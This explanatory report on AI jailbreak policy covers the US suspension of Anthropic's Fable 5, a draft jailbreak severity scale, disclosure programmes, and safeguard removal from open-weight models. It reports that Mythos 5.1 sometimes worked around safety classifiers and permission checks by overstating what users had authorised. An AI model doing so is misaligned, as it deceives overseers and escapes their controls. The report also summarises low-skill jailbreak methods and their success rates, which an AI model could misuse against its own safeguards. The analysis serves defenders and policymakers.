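Anthropic would call such a refusal a mistake, because it lists incident response and malware analysis as benign. A more accurate classifier could therefore reduce these refusals without giving attackers more help. Blocks on high-risk work are harder to remove, because Anthropic has to find out who is asking, and smaller security teams may find it hard to prove that they qualify.

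### Conditions and later versions

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to a letter Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

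Anthropic announced that it will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the repaired safeguards for independent testing, and provide its threat reports before publication. It also promised computing power and staff for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and it opened a new programme for reporting jailbreaks.

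Early access would probably not have prevented this episode by itself. Government testers had already attacked Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic had told officials the release date several times. Faster reporting might have helped more, because Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before Jassy raised it with the White House. Under the new commitments, the government might have heard about it from Anthropic, with a technical assessment and a repair plan.

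Public evidence suggests the safeguards have held up fairly well since. FAR.AI's later test found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic's September threat report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. However, Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. A classifier designed to catch malicious users may not be the right protection against a model that bypasses safeguards to complete a user's task.

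Anthropic kept Fable guarded and Mythos less restricted through the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The favourable results from the summer may not apply to that version.

### Recall or patch

The June order treated a jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a model, while the settlement treated it as a flaw to repair and included promises about how Anthropic would handle the next one. Either response can be reasonable, depending on what attackers could do during the repair. If Amazon's technique gave them only what GPT-5.5 already offered, the shutdown protected nobody and deprived defenders of a useful tool for nearly three weeks. If the technique could have been extended to flaws that only Mythos can find, leaving Fable online might have let attackers collect vulnerabilities that they would still have after the classifier was patched. The public evidence favours the first possibility,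 but most of it comes from Anthropic, and nobody has published the test that would rule out the second.

As a middle course, Anthropic could also have widened the safety margin at once by sending nearly all security-related questions to Opus 4.8, then narrowed it when the new classifier was ready. It had done something similar with biology at launch, and most customers would have kept the model for everything else. It is unclear whether this would have satisfied officials, since some of them reportedly wanted guardrails that could not fail.

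OpenAI accepted the government's request to delay GPT-5.6, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. The reported terms of Lutnick's June letter do not specify how serious a jailbreak must be for the department to use those tools again.

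## Scoring and reporting jailbreaks

Anthropic and American officials spent much of June 2026 arguing about how serious one jailbreak was, with no agreed scale for measuring severity. Developers also need such a scale when they receive two reports at once and must decide which flaw to fix first. Software companies have long shared the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

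### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. To place a jailbreak on the scale, a grader scores it on four axes:

- Capability gain is the jailbreak's uplift. The top score of 4 means that the model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up real experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
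- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

The first axis concerns hacking skill and the third concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because an attacker still needs expertise to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.

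The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example from common tutorials of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is CJS-0.

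Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which helps explain why the scores are added, since adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. On that reading, the total roughly represents the help each attacker gets, times the number of tasks, times the number of attackers able to use the technique. If the capability gain is zero, the whole product is zero, so it makes sense to stop scoring there.

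Adding the scores works better when the threat is many ordinary criminals than when it is one highly skilled group of hackers. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A prompt that gives a little help (1) with many tasks (4), is easy for beginners to use (4) and is posted on a public forum (4) might score 13. A technique that greatly speeds up experts (4) on a few tasks (1), takes skill to use (1) and has been reported only to the developer (0) might score 6. The forum prompt probably does more harm in the short term. But a state-backed group would have little use for it and would want the other technique far more, and may already have found it. The draft gives 0 for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps a technique confidential, although others could still discover it.

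Graders can correct for this by raising the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. It also suggests doing so when a fix is unlikely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

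### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month and getting it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The attacker gains a great deal, so the jailbreak scores high. Anthropic then imagines someone getting a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0.

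It is sensible to measure a jailbreak's harm by what it gives attackers beyond other available tools, but this makes it hard to set a fixed standard. Suppose a regulator had ruled in 2021 that models must not find Log4Shell or a list of similar flaws. Today the rule would block work that defenders do with an ordinary scanner, and it would not cover flaws that only the newest models can find. The regulator could instead fix the principle, for example that no jailbreak may give attackers more than other available tools do. That wording could stay the same, but testers would have to repeat the comparison whenever other tools improved.

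Scores can also rise over time. A technique known to one researcher scores higher for discoverability once somebody posts it online, and higher for ease of weaponization if somebody packages it as software. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer that uses levels to set repair deadlines has to rescore its open jailbreaks periodically.

Because the baseline moves, jailbreaks of a well-guarded model lose capability gain when a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Their scores fall even though attackers are better off than before. The scores still work for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but they are a misleading measure of public safety, and they let every developer downplay its own jailbreaks by pointing to the competitor with the weakest safeguards.

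### Lessons from software scores

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 commentary in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the draft but warns that CVSS has worked better for describing flaws in common terms than for deciding which to fix first. A CVSS score reflects how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is important. The newsletter cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing them at random. A US government directive has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

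The CJS scale could have the same problem. One technique might work both on a customer service chatbot and on an agent that can change a company's live systems. The axes describe the technique, so they do not distinguish between the two, though an attack on the agent could do far more damage. Software security teams partly make up for the limits of CVSS with a separate estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. AI developers should be better able than software companies to make such estimates, because they can search their own logs for the technique.

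The draft also has no axis for how many other models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, makes that number a main part of its score. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats a technique that works on ten models as fundamentally more dangerous than one that works on a single model. 0DIN says it scores hundreds of submissions a month this way. Gray Swan's agent contest showed that attacks on a well-defended model often work on others, so a developer that considers only its own model may underrate a reported jailbreak.

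In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, proposed its own CVSS-style scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The most visible change is that Anthropic's draft came from one company and its partners, while the Forum also includes Anthropic's main competitors. In June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was not listed.

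### How reports reach developers

A developer can't score a jailbreak until it hears about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe how hard it can be to report one. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. The table shows the reporting routes they described in August 2026.

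| Developer | Route for an outside report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Confidentiality agreement; no disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; publication once both sides agree on timing |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
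| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Jailbreaks are outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks are outside the disclosure programme |

Anthropic's two programmes differ sharply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it handled reports of cyber jailbreaks well. Nothing similar had happened with biology. Another possible explanation is that leaked instructions for a biological weapon could do more lasting harm than most leaked hacking techniques. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret, but hardly forbidding a researcher to mention a repaired flaw.

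The agreements also do not make clear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies, but Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allows this.

A researcher who is not accepted for a bounty programme, or who will not sign, has few good options. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the legal protection companies offer to people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. When he and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they could label an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to explain how they had produced it.

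Personal contacts help less than one might expect. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, and Gleave says that companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not promise to act. Some companies may be reluctant to engage at all because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone suing it for negligence, so a company may be legally safer if it never acknowledges the report.

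Some researchers respond by posting their jailbreaks on social media, and others stay away. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One was interested in the subject but called the agreement "a lot to ask". A few comments do not show how many skilled people the terms put off, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, makes the same complaint. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

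### The clearinghouse proposal

Software security has an older arrangement called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to repair it, usually a few months, and then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. It receives reports, works with every affected company on repairs and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

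Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. A report would pass through it as follows:

1. A researcher whose identity the clearinghouse has checked submits the jailbreak once, at any time of year.
2. Staff grade it against a rubric that all the leading developers helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the dangerous answers are real.
3. The clearinghouse tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It sets a limited period for repairs and helps the developers share training data for their classifiers.
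4. When the period ends, the researcher may publish and receives a bounty, which the developers fund. The clearinghouse publishes figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's repairs took.

Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rubrics and narrow their confidentiality agreements. Researchers could then tell governments and other affected companies what they found at any time, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share jailbreaks with each other routinely. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already do this under an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum's *Publications* page dates to March 2025, but the two want the Forum to disclose how much its members use it.

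In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, supplies only the first and third steps of the proposal, and works only if developers choose to respond. To judge a jailbreak for chemical weapons, someone has to read the answers and know whether they would work, so an organisation built around software flaws would need chemists.

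### The case for keeping jailbreaks secret

Developers have a serious reason to restrict the publication of jailbreaks, because an attacker may only have to paste one into a chat window. Using a published software flaw often takes more work, since the attacker has to write an exploit and then find a computer that still has the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason and agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

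Publishing a jailbreak after it has been repaired is in one respect safer than publishing a software flaw after a patch. A software patch protects only the people who install it, while a company that repairs a hosted model protects all its users at once. However, the repair may stop only the reported version of the jailbreak, and an attacker could build on the old prompt, as government testers did with weak jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after a repair. This is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders could not rerun the attack to check that the repair works. The clearinghouse would have to do that, which the proposal does not mention.

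Google instead objects that repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that reporting tools inside its products suit jailbreaks better than a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this claim, at least for variants of a known attack. Anthropic estimates that even a new classifier design takes weeks or months. A repair period of a few months would therefore cover many cases.

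Some jailbreaks will take longer to fix, and a deadline could then force a developer to choose between a hasty repair and having an unfixed flaw published. That is a good reason to let the clearinghouse extend the deadline. It does not justify Google's choice of the feedback button as the reporting channel, because even a slow repair has to start with someone explaining the method, and the button gives them no place to do that.

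The right response to some reports may be to make no repair. During the dispute over Fable 5, Willison quoted an argument that the reported prompts were defensive requests, and that removing the ability they relied on would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A clearinghouse that publishes repair times would push developers towards blocking such requests, because a developer that rightly refused to act would look slow. The clearinghouse would need to record when a developer declines to make a repair, and why.

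A clearinghouse would be a better target for thieves than any one developer's inbox, because it would hold working, unrepaired jailbreaks for many companies' models. Some developers may also refuse to join a voluntary scheme, because since June 2026 they have had reason to fear that a report to the government could lead to a suspension before their own staff have finished checking the report. This is a weaker reason for Anthropic to refuse, since it has already promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

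### Who decides the grade

Developers now usually grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, and they benefit from low grades. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a serious jailbreak undermines that claim. It can also lead to a larger bounty payment, angry customers or, as Anthropic found, a government order.

The rule against lowering a CJS level protects against this only at the last step, after someone has chosen the four scores. A zero for capability gain makes a jailbreak CJS-0 whatever the other three scores would have been. If weaker models could match everything that Amazon's technique got from Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, the technique would be CJS-0, and the government would have suspended the model over a jailbreak rated informational on Anthropic's scale. Uplift is still the right thing to measure, but Anthropic's critics doubted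 its claim about weaker models, so they would also dispute the score.

The Frontier Model Forum's sponsorship spreads this conflict of interest across six companies but doesn't remove it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares such an arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system, and would prefer that an independent body score jailbreaks. It favors OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. Other founding members include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and American government agencies.

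Outside researchers have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade can bring more money and attention. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so it also stands to gain if people take jailbreaks more seriously. A government that has restricted a model will prefer a grade that justifies the decision. Even the proposed clearinghouse would pay its bounties with money from the companies whose models it grades, though no single company could suppress a report.

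Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a partial remedy until a clearinghouse exists. A researcher could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the case in published statistics. The scale itself could be tested with little effort if company staff, government testers and outside researchers separately scored the same twenty repaired jailbreaks and published the results. If their scores often differed by two levels, the scale would be too unreliable for setting repair deadlines, let alone for deciding whether a model stays on sale.

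## Models whose weights are public

If everyone uses a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can fix a known jailbreak for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own computer. The developer cannot change these copies, so attackers can keep finding new jailbreaks after release that the developer has no way to fix in them.

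### What a developer gives up

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control who has access, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge or withdraw the model. If a government restricted an open-weight model as the United States restricted Fable 5, the developer could stop hosting it but could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

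The remaining safeguard is mostly refusal training, which anyone who has the weights can undo with further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing protections consistently fail after several hundred training steps or fewer, each step being one small update to the weights. For example, Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, at about $1,200.

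The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker needs computing power and software that connects the model to useful tools. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory takes at least ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most people will therefore pay a hosting company to run such a model, and that company could screen requests and close accounts. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent the chips and run the model privately.

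### Tests of current models

In May 2026 FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent it harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request they made directly. They then tried three attacks that need little skill, and each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain:

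| Attack | Overall success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The public jailbreak worked without any changes, so DeepSeek either had not tried to block it or had failed to.

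FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own service, so they did not require the weights. DeepSeek could still fix that service, for example by adding classifiers, but it could not fix the downloaded copies. The published account omits the number of requests and the grading method, and it does not compare the answers with what an attacker could find elsewhere. These gaps matter for judging uplift, but they hardly affect the conclusion that the refusals were easy to get past, because the rates are so close to 100%.

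In September 2026, Scale, a company that red-teams models for developers, compared open and closed models by sending six of them 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking skill and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports violations on 44% of prompts for the leading open-weight model. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the two best.

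This was a static test with one message per conversation, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, the way attackers use them. They do not name the six models. The figures also do not show how many harmless requests each model refused, so some of the closed models' advantage may come from excessive caution. However, 44% probably understates what a determined attacker could get from the open model, because anyone with a copy can retry without limit and could remove the refusals altogether by retraining it.

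Anthropic's tests found that GLM-5.3 combines weak safeguards with high capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 also built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly in April 2026. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and benefits from such a warning, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already published its own assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

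### Testing for the worst case

Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a useful test before release has to measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model. To simulate an attacker, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They used web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats for the first, and a coding environment with hacking challenges for the second. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, the resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not rate as highly dangerous in either area. It might have been marginally better at biology than other open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

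This is the old inability argument, which developers of the most capable closed models were abandoning at about the same time. Open-weight developers have little else to rely on. The argument also has to hold for longer, because attackers can use training methods and tools invented after the release, whereas OpenAI could test only those it had in 2025.

Another problem with comparing a new model to existing open ones is that, if each developer goes slightly beyond the last release, a series of harmless-looking steps can end with a very dangerous model that anyone can download. Thinking Machines, which develops open models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a finding of no added danger is not sufficient on its own. The company proposes widening access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. A model held back at first may become safe enough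 to publish once defences have improved. Staged access lets the developer learn some of what normally emerges after a release before it takes the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it already has. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge, so that an attacker has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether this protection lasts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

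The researchers' fullest filter has two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a list that includes words such as "pathogen", which lets through more than 90% of the text. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes documents it labels dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms.

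The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of biology questions chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous facts. A model that always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that a model could answer by such guesswork. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities did not decline.

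O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing methods. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues had also broken, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

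That is the best result so far for a safeguard that has to withstand attackers who have the model's weights. But each retraining run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 an hour per chip. A serious group could spend far more. The models were also small, and a weapon-maker needs more than answers to factual questions.

The weak point of filtering is material that the attacker supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding Circuit Breakers largely stopped this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers reply that if a search engine can find the text, the attacker could read it directly, so the model adds little. That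 is reasonable for isolated facts, but less convincing when a novice has the right papers and needs an explanation of how they fit together.

Filtering is harder for cyberattacks because much of hacking is programming, which customers want. Moonshot found this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 announced in October 2026. The model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the later training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

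Moonshot then compared versions on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The table gives the scores reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
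| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro started from a model that Moonshot had already trained, so the comparison is not a fair test of filtering from the start of training. It also does not show whether a user could recover the lost skill by retraining on security data, a question *Deep Ignorance* examined for biology.

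Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own test it succeeded, because the released version scores below DeepSeek's model, but a model that solves 81% of these tasks is still a powerful hacking tool. Publishing the figures was useful, and other developers could make the same comparison.

### The case for publishing weights

An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and keep using it even if the developer changes its mind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on their phones without a signal. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute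 for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

Published weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. AISI uses them in some of its safety research. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering does inside them. Outsiders cannot study a company's private classifiers in this way.

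Open models help security staff by doing work that closed models refuse. Hugging Face had to switch to one while investigating the break-in of July 2026. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* reports that Kimi K3 succeeded on 68.4% of 697 security tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 53.7%, GPT-5.5 on 47.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 5.9%. Claude presumably scored so low because its safeguards blocked most of the tasks. Fireworks sells access to open models, so it had a reason to publicise this test. Moonshot likewise argues that its model can help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review.

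Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, concedes that the cyber risk is more tangible than earlier fears about open models. But according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, he noted in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of the total harm, because a model running on an attacker's own machines leaves no logs for a developer to search, and a victim can rarely tell which model helped write an exploit.

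The case for openness is weakest in biology, where the potential harm is much larger. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one person's guess that openly releasing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Even so, it argues that open models could reduce the larger danger of humans losing control of AI, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

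### Resilience outside the model

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, society can prepare for attackers who have them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central.

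In computer security, resilience means finding and patching flaws before attackers use them, and keeping systems separate enough that one break-in does not expose everything. In biology, it includes screening DNA orders, in which the manufacturer compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer got help from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, but only if every company that could fill the order does it.

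Resilience work has begun to receive funding. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches. OpenAI plans to offer free coverage to some open-source projects.

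The usual reply is that resilience takes time to build, and that safeguards on closed models provide that time. The best example is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. From April 2026, the company gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 was released in August. That is a substantial head start, although developers still have to patch the vulnerabilities and users have to install the patches.

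Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. The two positions conflict mainly over money and attention, because a company or government that relies on safeguards alone will accomplish little in the time they provide.

### How long the head start lasts

The lag between closed and open models sets a rough upper limit on that time. AISI measures the lag by comparing how models perform on cyber tasks, and so does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index and counts the days since closed models first reached the same score as an open model.

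| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber, so the lag seems to have shrunk since then. A single release can also change it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open developer followed that rule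 and stayed only three months behind, safeguards on closed models could delay misuse by only about three months.

Defenders get the full lag only if attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime. Restricting the model to trusted organisations comes closest to preventing that. Releasing it publicly with safeguards gives defenders less time if somebody finds a reliable jailbreak early, though the developer can at least fix the weakness.

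The months before an open model matches a closed one help some defenders much more than others. Suppose a closed model that can find a new kind of software flaw appears in January, and an open model catches up in May. A software company that patches its products by March is safe from attackers using the open model, but a hospital that cannot install the patch until October is exposed for five months. In biology, four months might be enough for DNA suppliers to update their screening lists, but not to develop, test and stockpile a new vaccine.

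## Certificates, continuing duties and the law

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so any rule about that model's safety has to take effect before release. Supporters of certification want a pre-release rule for every powerful model, including those that developers could still fix after release. An authority would set a fixed standard, and no company could release a model until it had shown that the model met it.

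### The case for a standard before release

Certification puts the burden of proof on the developer. Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, so on release day nobody knows how well a new model's safeguards will hold. Certification requires the developer to resolve that doubt before releasing the model, where it might otherwise leave outsiders to find the flaws afterwards. Supporters think this is fairer because the developer profits from the release and has the best access to the evidence.

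Some harm also can't be repaired. Anthropic closed the accounts of the hackers who used Claude in 2025, but that didn't undo the theft of the data they had taken. If someone used a model to make and release a virus, a better classifier wouldn't help the people already infected.

Supporters of certification also worry that developers can use "continuous improvement" to excuse almost any launch. AISI found jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released the model after mitigating them. Someone who sees safety as a continuing contest might say the process worked. Certification supporters would ask which test result would have stopped the launch. If none would have, OpenAI used the tests to guide repairs but not to decide whether the model was safe enough to launch.

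In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies have taken over the job of defining "safe enough". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They cite Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to invent risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He also held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept, whereas AI companies now do both for their own models.

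Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", meaning that it borrows the vocabulary of safety engineering and drops the rigour:

| Term | Established meaning | Meaning in the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in a particular use | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities |
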